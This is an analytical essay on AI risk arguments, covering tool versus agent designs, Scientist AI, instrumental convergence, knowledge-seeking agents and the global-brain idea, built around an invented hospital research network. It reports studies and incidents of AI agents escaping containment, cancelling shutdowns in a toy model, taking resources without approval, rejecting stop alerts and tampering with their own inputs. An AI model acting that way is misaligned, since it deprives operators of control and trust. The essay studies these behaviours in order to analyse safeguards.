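In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, published in the biology journal *Organisms*, Hossaini (2025) uses a similar criterion but reaches a much more worrying conclusion. He defines an agent as a self-producing system that can reproduce and can capture energy to keep itself going. A bacterium qualifies, but a virus doesn't, because it is inert outside a living cell. Evolution produced such agents long before it produced intelligence, so Hossaini thinks people who worry about superintelligence may be watching for the wrong thing. A machine that sought energy and built its own replacements could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels without being intelligent.

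His evidence is that simple bodies can do difficult things. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number, by flying past the targets in a particular pattern, and an artificial network of four neurons can do something similar. A slime mould solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a small neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its limited vision and movement made the task easier. But none of these examples includes a machine that makes its own replacements, which is the step the danger depends on.

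Hossaini recommends engineering standards that stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings. He also suggests energy audits of digital systems, and a search of the internet for unusual flows of energy and information, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. The audits seem more useful than the ban. A strict ban would cover a harmless solar-powered weather station but not a program that copied itself onto other people's servers, because the program would run on electricity that the servers' owners pay for.

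A network that does not reproduce itself and has no goals in Jaeger's sense can still do harm. If the library network merges two conflicting trials into one vague entry and a doctor therefore prescribes the wrong dose, the harm to the patient is the same whether or not the network had a goal of its own.

Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that an AI with general intelligence and aims that conflict with ours will end up "running free outside its preconfigured computational environment". In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, described several months of incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These incidents don't strictly refute Jaeger, who was writing about general intelligence. He could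 also reply that the agents were still working for someone else, since people had assigned the tasks. But if agents can escape containment while pursuing goals that people gave them, a network's lack of its own goals is not very reassuring.

### Drexler's AI services

The engineering argument doesn't depend on a definition of life. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that most earlier studies pictured a superintelligent system as a single mind that chooses whatever best serves its goals. That picture began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler starts instead with how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks.

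The older picture came with a well-known argument from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that was better than people at all such tasks could design an even better one, and so on, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Drexler accepts that improvement could feed on itself but doesn't think it needs a single machine. Shah's (2019) summary of the report explains that each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a text or diagnosing a disease. AI research is also made up of tasks. One service could propose a new design, another could train it and another could test it, and developers could use the result to improve all three. Progress would then speed up even though none of the services was trying to improve itself.

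Drexler accepts that people may build agents, but he thinks AI progress doesn't require them. In a sentence quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he calls them "a class of service-providing products", which customers can buy.

The library network could work this way, with one service extracting findings from papers, another scoring their uncertainty, and a third ranking the gaps. Each would return its result and stop. This is a strong reply to the claim that a self-improving network must contain a single will driving it. It is a weaker reply to the earlier example of the neglected journals, in which every agent had a bounded task and the trouble came from how the agents affected one another.

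### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal is stricter than Drexler's because it tries to remove goals from the most capable part of the system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that learns only to give accurate probabilities that a scan is healthy or diseased prefers neither result. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the preferences and limits the system's actions to calculating probabilities.

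It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The weight of a theory T, given data D, is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T)),

where P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data and L(T) is the length of its shortest description in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so simple theories have an advantage unless the data favour a longer one. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the system averages over the theories:

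P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T).

In an invented example, a doctor asks how likely a patient on drug A is to have a serious bleed after starting fish-oil capsules. Two theories fit the existing reports equally well. One takes 10 bits to describe and puts the risk at 1%. The other takes 12 bits, because it includes an interaction between the drug and the oil, and puts the risk at 26%. The shorter theory gets four times the weight, so the answer is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 26% = 6%. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 1%.

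No computer can go through every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. The world model learns from real observations, then generates as many artificial cases as computing power allows for the inference machine to train on. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the single correct value. The system can also give reasons for its answer and justify any of them in more detail if a user asks. Another copy of the system can act as a guardrail, withholding any answer that it estimates is too likely to cause harm.

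Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Its most important publication since then is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument for safety. The paper adds two rules for training. The training data must distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training must also never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer.

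The second rule exists because a forecast can make itself come true. If the system predicts that a treatment will fail, doctors may stop using it, and then nobody will find out that it works. A training process that rewarded the system whenever later events matched its forecasts would favour forecasts like this. Each training run therefore uses a fixed set of data. Later results can enter the data for the next run as ordinary observations, but developers can't use them to choose between versions of the current system.

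The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, all hiding the same danger, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind them. The paper also specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but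 it doesn't supply a finished method.

The theorem covers only the hidden goals of one predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that other developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. The library network would have many agents interacting all day, so the proof can't show that the whole network is safe, even if every part passes.

LawZero has also published a study in which language models detected when researchers disturbed their internal signals, and could often identify which sentence was affected. Some could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. If so, good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

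### Why people turn tools into agents

The most common reply to these arguments is that people will not keep a good tool as just a tool, but will let it act. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only supply information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems which act. As an example of the difference in efficiency, a hospital whose system books a laboratory test overnight will usually have its answer sooner than one whose system waits for a committee.

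Branwen's claim about intelligence rests on the small actions a system takes when it decides what to read, which calculation to run and when to stop. A system that learns from the results of these decisions can get better at learning. Branwen concludes that every problem is ultimately one of learning to act by trial and reward. This may go too far, since language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, but it describes the library network very well.

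Branwen seems to be right about demand so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies build agents because their users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026 to its work on an alternative to agents. That money pays for research, but it doesn't show whether hospitals would choose the finished product over an agent.

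A tool may even recommend that people give it more control. *Tools want to become agents* describes a system that only writes plans. Someone asks it for the best plan that uses the resources they have, including the system itself, which may be the most capable of them. The best plan is then likely to put the system in charge of something. This can happen without the system wanting power, as long as it is good at planning. The person can still refuse, but they would have to accept a plan that looks worse.

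Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would only need a program that repeatedly asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. Buehler's loop shows that this takes little code.

The library network comes close to this once it fills gaps by itself. A predictor can estimate the possible results of a hundred experiments, and ordinary software can rank them by how much each is likely to reduce uncertainty. These steps are only calculations. But if the software then starts the top-ranked experiment, it spends money, may recruit patients, and affects what the next version of the network will learn. It does this because it ranks a less uncertain map above a more uncertain one. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, that is goal-directedness together with the ability to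 act, even if the predictor inside has no preferences.

### How to keep the library network a tool

The most important change would be to separate ranking the gaps from deciding whether to fill them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a division of labour in which scientists choose the experiments, while AI reviews the hypotheses and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

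Medicine is well suited to requiring human approval because its experiments are slow. In mathematics, as Zitnik notes, a program can often check a candidate solution almost at once, so waiting for a person would waste most of that advantage. A clinical trial may take six months, and waiting a day for approval adds only about half a per cent. Branwen's point about efficiency is therefore much weaker for trials than for reading papers, where ten minutes of human review could take longer than the reading. It would make sense to require a person's approval for experiments, access to patient records and changes to the servers, and to let the network read published papers without asking.

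The network would still need limits on what it reads, or its agents could learn to avoid certain journals, as in the earlier example. Following LawZero's rule, the hospitals should train each version on a fixed collection and never reward it for a fall in the score. They should also have librarians, or a random draw, choose part of the collection, so that neglected journals still appear in it. The scoring software should run where the agents can't edit it.

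Time limits would help too. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes a learning system explicitly as a tool, not an organism. The system can explore out of something like curiosity, but its users set deadlines that keep the exploration relevant to their goals, and it has to respond at once when they change the task. In the library network, each agent could receive one question and a deadline, and lose its access when the deadline passes. An agent that found something interesting would have to report it and let a person decide whether to pursue it.

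A different precaution, drawn from the life-based argument, is to keep the network dependent on people for its existence. If it could rent servers, pay for them by selling its findings, and copy itself to new machines when old ones failed, no single hospital could end it by cutting off the electricity. Jaeger would still call it a tool, because it couldn't make a chip. The members could prevent this independence by keeping the server contracts in their own names and renewing them every few months. They could also compare the electricity the network uses with the work recorded in its logs, which is a small version of Hossaini's audit.

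These rules make the network less attractive, since it would need permission before changing the machines it runs on. They also depend on people using their power to refuse. If they approve the first item on the list every morning for a year, the ranking software determines which experiments are run, even if the procedure leaves that decision to the staff.

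## The view that filling gaps in knowledge leads to seeking resources and influence

If the library network's software counts future gains as well as immediate ones, a request for more servers can rank above any single trial on its morning list, because extra servers would help fill many gaps later. Access to another hospital's patient records, or a say in which trials get funding, can rank above a trial for the same reason. On this view, a network that people built only to learn would tend to seek resources and influence without anyone asking it to. These are instrumental goals, meaning things a system seeks because they help with almost any other goal.

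The argument treats knowledge as a quantity that a system can add up and maximise, so it is easiest to follow with numbers.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose doctors want to know whether drug A prevents strokes, and the network puts the probability of a yes at p. Information theorists measure this uncertainty by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

in units called bits. The entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 bits when p is 90%, and zero when the network is certain. The information gain from a source is the entropy before the network consults it, minus the entropy that the network expects to have left afterwards. A trial that always gives the right answer leaves none. It is therefore worth 1 bit at 50%, but only about 0.47 bits at 90%, where the network could already make a good guess.

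A source can be surprising without being informative. For example, a broken heart monitor might show a 0 or a 1 at random every second. Nobody can predict the next digit, but seeing it leaves the network just as uncertain about everything else, including later digits, so the information gain is 0 bits. If a programmer rewarded the network for surprise instead, which is −log₂ P for an observation of probability P, every digit would give it a reward of 1 bit and it would watch the monitor for ever.

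| Source | Information gain | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable answer to a question at 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reliable answer to a question at 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Answer to a question at 50% from a source that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Random digits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Most medical studies are like the third source. A journal full of fabricated results is close to the fourth, and a network that sought surprise would keep reading it.

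### Why a second probe pays

Suppose a system instructed only to answer questions has ten steps and one probe, a device that can answer one yes-or-no question per step. If both answers to each question are equally likely, each question yields one bit. The system gains 10 bits if it starts asking at once. If it spends the first step getting a second probe, it has two probes for nine steps and gains 18. With T steps in all, it gains T bits with one probe and 2(T − 1) if it gets the second probe first, so getting the second probe gains more whenever there are more than two steps.

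The system can build more than two probes. If each step of building adds one probe, the best plan is to build for four or five steps, which yields 30 bits. If every probe can copy itself in one step, the best plan is to copy for eight steps and ask questions only in the last two, which yields 512 bits. Someone who watched only the first eight steps would see the system answer no questions and might well conclude that its goal was to make probes.

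A probe can also be a person or an institution. If the network persuades a second hospital to run the trials it suggests, the arithmetic is the same, so influence over people counts as a resource. Staying switched on is also valuable. If the operators plan to turn the network off after three steps, it will gain 3 bits, but if it can spend one step cancelling the shutdown, it will gain 9.

These results depend on several assumptions, and the easiest to relax is that resources take almost no time to get. If a second probe takes c steps to get, it helps only when T is greater than 2c, so over ten steps, getting a probe that took six would be a mistake. The results also assume a large supply of questions, which medicine is likely to have. With only ten questions, a second probe would finish the work sooner but would not increase the number answered.

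A short horizon removes the incentive, since with two steps the system gains 2 bits either way. This is another reason to give each agent one question and a deadline. Discounting later answers is much less effective. If the system runs indefinitely but values each step's answers at a fraction γ of the previous step's, a second probe is still worthwhile when γ is more than one half, so only a system that discounts very steeply would do without one.

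A penalty deters the system only if it exceeds the value of the second probe, which grows with the number of steps. Over ten steps the probe is worth an extra 8 bits, so a penalty of more than 8 bits would work. Over a hundred steps it is worth an extra 98 bits, and the same penalty would have little effect. Requiring a person's signature for every new probe works for any number of steps, provided that the system has no influence over who signs.

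The argument also requires the system to look ahead. Adding a second probe brings no immediate gain, so software that ranked actions only by immediate gain would never choose it. If the library network picks each search only for the fall in uncertainty it expects from that search, the argument doesn't yet apply to it. But the network also improves itself by keeping the changes that work. If it tries small changes to its own setup and keeps those that led to a good month, it will tend to keep the ones that brought in more servers, even though no part of it planned to acquire them.

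### Agents that seek only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the French computer scientist Laurent Orseau (2011) describes an ideal knowledge-seeker, an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. The agent starts with every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. Each observation rules out the programs that predicted something else, and the agent picks the actions it expects to rule out programs with the most total weight. Scientist AI weighs its theories in a similar way, but it doesn't choose actions.

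No real computer could run Orseau's agent, because the list of programs is infinite, but it is still useful as a limiting case. Most learning agents have to divide their time between exploring and collecting the rewards they already know about. For Orseau's agent, exploring is the reward, as he explained in an interview (Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

The 2011 agent had the heart-monitor problem. It worked only in worlds without chance, and Orseau admitted that elsewhere it might stare at a detuned television for ever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired it by rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs instead of surprise. If w(ν) is the weight the agent gives to a possible world ν before an observation, and w′(ν) is the weight afterwards, the gain is

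Σ w′(ν) log₂ (w′(ν) / w(ν)),

added up over all the worlds it considers. A digit that every world predicted equally well leaves the weights unchanged, so each ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the agent gains nothing. If the agent isn't yet sure that the digits are random, the first few are worth something, because they might reveal a pattern. Their value fades as the pattern fails to appear. In worlds without chance the two agents have the same goal, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

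The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning progress as a reward that is easier to compute. The system's reward is how much better it can predict or compress its data after learning something. If it needed 1,000 bits to store a set of patient records and finds a pattern that reduces this to 900, its reward is 100 bits. It gets no reward for studying random digits, which never become more compressible, or a subject it fully understands, where no improvement is left. Because the measure depends on the learner, however, it doesn't distinguish a real pattern that the system can't yet grasp from noise. A system that could edit its own memory might also forget a lesson and get the reward for learning it again.

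### Whether such an agent would deceive itself

A system that can change its own machinery can also interfere with its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) represent this with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it, and ask what four kinds of ideal agent would do with one.

An agent that maximises a reward signal would set the box to show the maximum reward. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would make the box show that result. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to replace them with a sequence simple enough to predict. The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from data that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims without fully proving them, but their reasoning about the knowledge-seeker is persuasive.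 Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge might be the only interesting goal an agent can't fake, though he wasn't certain.

This probably isn't the only goal that keeps an agent from deceiving itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that a goal about the agent's model of the world, instead of its raw inputs, can do so too. The model has to be accurate, though. In the paper's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

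The library network looks more like the agent that seeks correct predictions than like the knowledge-seeker. Its operators reward it for a low uncertainty score, and it can lower the score with vague merged entries, which act as a small delusion box. The network could also make the world easier to predict. If it persuaded every hospital to use the same treatment and to stop running trials that might contradict it, the map would receive fewer surprising results. Orseau warns against confusing the two goals for much the same reason. An agent that only wanted good predictions might enter a trap where every observation was identical, whereas a knowledge-seeker would see no value in going there. Of two networks told to "reduce uncertainty", one could therefore use its influence to start trials and the other to stop them.

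Ring and Orseau also consider what happens when the outside world can rewrite an agent's code. The reward-maximiser behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it can give itself full reward for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeker has to keep finding new things to learn, so survival alone isn't enough. But a damaged version of it might choose its actions badly, so it still tries to prevent changes to its code and explores more cautiously.

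They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, in the sense that it would do what its design specifies. The exception is serious for the hospitals, because they would correct the network by rewriting its code if it went wrong.

### Whether a curious AI would spare people

Elon Musk went further when he launched xAI in 2023. He suggested that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is "just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes the plan and argues against it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

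Musk's argument has some merit. An agent that wants to learn about cities has a reason not to destroy the last one, and the 2013 knowledge-seeker avoids traps that it could never leave. But people would be safe only if observing them always yielded more information than any other use of the land and energy they use. Suppose that watching a city yields 1 bit a step, while the city's electricity could power two probes that yield 1 bit each somewhere else. The system would learn more by taking the electricity.

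Alexander doubts that they would. He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might scan people once and then study simulations instead because they take fewer resources. Even if it began by helping people flourish, it would eventually learn what flourishing looks like and might move on to other experiments. Researchers have done the same with rats, building contented colonies, learning what happens in them, and then returning to less pleasant experiments.

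His second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that sends probes to Neptune may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system. Another might be curious only about things that exist, and so forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

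Alexander also suggests that a curious AI might replace people with random noise, since noise is more complex by some definitions. This objection applies to a system that seeks surprise or complexity, but not to the repaired knowledge-seeker, for which noise is worthless. More broadly, he suspects that something very boring will satisfy almost any formal definition of curiosity better than people do, and this problem applies to information gain too. If a grain of sand is equally likely to lie to the left or right of a line, a reliable answer is worth 1 bit. Confirming that a cancer drug works, when it already has a 90% chance of working, is worth less than half as much. Information gain counts bits regardless of what they are about, so such a system could spend a very long time studying the sand on a beach.

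The library network has the same fault on a smaller scale, because its map must contain thousands of uncertain findings that no patient will ever need. Its operators can deal with this by weighting each question by the number of lives it affects. But then the network's priorities come from people's values, not from curiosity as Musk hoped.

Someone whose AI follows orders can tell it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts to hurt people, but if the AI's basic goal is curiosity, a later order may have no effect. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a case involving xAI's own chatbot, Grok. After it was instructed not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried to change the instructions and complained that the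 problem lay deeper in the model. The episode supports Alexander's point that developers can't reliably install the goal they have in mind, though it shows little about curiosity as a goal.

### Drives that follow from almost any goal

The probe example doesn't depend on curiosity. If each probe delivered a parcel instead of answering a question, a second probe would still raise the total from 10 to 18. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper that later writers on AI risk often cite. He argues that, "unless explicitly counteracted", sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to study and improve their own workings, state their goals more precisely, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. These tendencies could lead an AI to do harm even if its goal is harmless.

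One criticism is that real systems may not maximise anything. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on Responsible Intelligent Systems, an AI ethics blog at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already exist, for which the goal always justifies the means. On this reading, a chess program would threaten anything that stood between it and a win. Real chess programs don't do this. More computing power would help them win, but they can only make moves on a board. Language models are a harder case, because they can take many kinds of action. Even so, a model that developers rewarded for good answers needn't contain a running total that it is trying to increase.

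This criticism is more convincing for language models than for the library network, which has an explicit score and software that ranks actions by their effect on it. The network can also come to act like a maximiser by keeping whichever changes improved the score.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes a different step. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that the first is plausible but argues that the others don't follow. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

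The probe in the example has one goal and no such competing concerns, so the example easily proves the first claim but is much less informative about the second.

Thorstad's main test case comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligent system that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than today's best. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. The refusal is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do partway through a long task, when the harmful step may look like an ordinary change of settings.

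He also discusses a simple game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was an instrumental goal, but because keys had always been useful in training, the agent came to collect them for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks more capable systems with broader training are much less likely to make such a mistake. He is surely right about the chests, but it is less clear that he is right about a library network that has spent years in conditions where more servers always helped.

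In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the idea may predict little, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, five hundred servers would be more useful than access to patient records for a network that reads papers, but less useful for one that plans trials. He argues that the idea predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which a network that needs a technician to change its disks is unlikely to have.

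### What trained models do

Several groups have tested whether trained models behave in these ways. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. This is a natural place to look for instrumental goals if rewarding success produces them. At each of 16 stages the model responded to the same 76 prompts, and another AI model judged whether the responses contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown, running copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share judged to contain such reasoning rose from 25% before this training to 46% early in it, then fell to 12% by the end.

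So more training of this kind didn't steadily produce more instrumental reasoning. The peak is also less certain than it looks, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at that stage, compared with 88% at the end. The test scored the model's written responses rather than its actions, and none of its categories was specifically about taking resources.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer, where they could take more access or resources than their work required. Each model had ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what a task needed, such as adding the model's own public key to the main administrator account so that it could log in again later. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of these. The corrected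 rates ranged from zero to about 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but this was partly due to confusion, since the model could see the queue of later tasks and sometimes started the next one without being asked. Resource acquisition averaged under 1% before correction.

Threatening to terminate the models didn't make them seek power more often overall, and the rate was lower with the threat alone than without it. The rate was higher on longer tasks, at 8.7% for those of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those of five or fewer. Models also resisted being stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of security alerts telling it to abandon its task, even though they carried the correct code, because they arrived as ordinary user messages and it took them for attempts to trick it. These refusals would be a problem for an operator who needed to stop the model, whatever the reason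 for them. Azarm and colleagues didn't count them as power-seeking, and caution about impostors explains them at least as well as a wish to carry on.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. It is the most informative test because it varied how useful the shortcut was. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down for lack of money, and the agent could either request a budget extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

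When the researchers blocked the official route, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When they allowed the shortcut but made it useless for the task, models took it in about 0.5% of runs, compared with about 8% when it was allowed and useful. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. This roughly fits the probe example, in which a system takes more when taking more helps. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users, and in most cases the model had tried the official route first.

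Studies in 2025 reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a follow-up found that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for gaining information or let it run for months, so they test the argument under conditions where it predicts the least seeking of resources and influence. Low rates in short tests are also compatible with rare but serious events, such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026.

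In one of the budget runs, the official route was blocked, and the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, noting that the finance department would sort it out later. In another, GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. If the library network kept whichever agents finished more of their tasks, it would keep the ones that behaved like GLM-5.1.

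## The view that a whole network can acquire goals that none of its parts has

If the library network kept such agents, its behaviour would change although none of the agents had changed. Operators who compared every agent's instructions before and after would find the same text. Some writers believe that something similar can happen on a much larger scale, with a network coming to pursue a goal that none of its members, human or machine, is pursuing. Early supporters of the idea expected a worldwide network to solve problems that no person could solve alone, and the warnings came later.

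### The hopeful version

Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces the hope to several older ideas. In the nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer described society as an organism that had no brain because its consciousness was spread among all its members. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone, which he expected to lead to peace. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982.

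Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, applied the phrase to the internet. They compared a person at a workstation to a nerve cell, and a message between workstations to a signal between nerve cells. They expected that once the network had enough people, enough connections of the right kind, and enough activity to pass some threshold, it would change quite suddenly into a system that could process information better than any individual.

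They thought this might happen soon because the world's population, 5.7 billion in 1994, seemed close to ten billion. Russell had noticed that a simple cell contains about ten billion atoms, not counting its water, and that the thinking part of the human brain contains about ten billion nerve cells. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and points out that the usual estimate for the brain is now 100 billion.

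Their account of how a network finds an answer is more convincing. Suppose only one person in the world knows the answer. Someone who needs it calls the acquaintance most likely to know someone who might have it, that acquaintance suggests someone else, and so on. If everyone has k acquaintances and no two people share any, d calls can reach any of kᵈ people. Five calls could reach any of ten billion people if everyone has 100 acquaintances, and ten calls could if everyone has ten. These figures agree with Mayer-Kress and Barczys's estimate of five to ten calls.

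However, this calculation shows only that a short route exists. A caller who picked at random from 100 names each time would have one chance in ten billion of following it, so the method depends on people knowing what their friends know. It also fails where groups don't talk to each other. In Mayer-Kress and Barczys's example, the person with the answer works down the hall, but the caller is a physicist who never speaks to engineers. Research on fish oil and research on Raynaud's disease were separated like this until Swanson connected them.

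Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed a way for the web to learn useful routes automatically from readers' clicks. A link gets stronger each time readers follow it. If many readers go from page A to page B and straight on to page C, the web creates a direct link from A to C. This resembles the Hebbian learning in Watson's networks. Readers would improve the web for everyone by using it, and Heylighen thinks this removes the incentive to take from a shared system without contributing.

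A simple invented model shows how such a web could seem to develop preferences. A page on heart disease has two equally useful links, one about aspirin and one about fish oil, and each starts with one click. Each new reader chooses a link with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. In the long run, the fish-oil link's share is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%, so in one case out of five, at least 90% of readers end up choosing the same link.

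The imbalance towards fish oil, like the heart-disease hub on the library network's map, is a habit and not a goal, because the web would do nothing to restore it if an engineer deleted some of the clicks. Someone who saw only the final figures might still say that the web prefers fish oil, though no reader has that preference.

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the mid-1990s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the internet an infant mind that would grow up over the next couple of decades. In his design, WebMind, each page is an active program instead of a fixed document. A new page moves around the network until it finds the pages most like it. It then passes "activation" along its links, and a page that receives a lot of activation searches for new links. Similar pages form clusters, and clusters form larger categories. Goertzel expected the whole network to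 settle into an attractor, with a memory and a way of thinking that nobody had programmed into any page.

He didn't expect this to happen without careful design. He wrote that a random collection of clever agents is no more likely to become a mind than a random collection of pieces of cortex is to become a working brain.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer designer Danny Hillis warned about the "seductive idea" that a network would start to think once it had enough parts. The idea appeals to builders because they wouldn't have to understand intelligence first, but it doesn't specify what to connect to what, or why the result would work. Hillis draws a comparison with fluid simulation, in which a computer can reproduce realistic whirlpools with billions of very unrealistic particles, provided that the particles conserve energy and never appear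 or vanish. The simulation works because physicists who knew a lot about fluids chose which laws to keep.

Language models have made this warning partly out of date. Developers built them without understanding in detail how they work, largely by making the networks and their training data bigger. But developers also trained the models, adjusting the links to make them better at predicting text, rather than just connecting the parts and waiting. Supporters of a global brain had no comparable measure for the internet as a whole. Heylighen himself accuses some of them of "wishful thinking", and in 2011 he considered even Wikipedia far from an active, autonomous global brain.

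### Schneider's argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider revived the idea with language models in mind, but she was much less optimistic about it. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) argues that many people already belong to a global brain or soon will.

Schneider starts from the premise that AI will keep improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". The term covers superintelligent systems, which would outdo people at everything, and "savant" systems, which combine extraordinary abilities with serious faults. She considers the premise already true because language models are savant systems, which can write a ten-page paper in seconds but can also invent the facts in it.

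Her next premise is that at least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, which is present on the internet worldwide and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. She imagines, for example, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, might connect its search, email, maps and translation services more and more closely until they formed an "Alphabet Global Brain".

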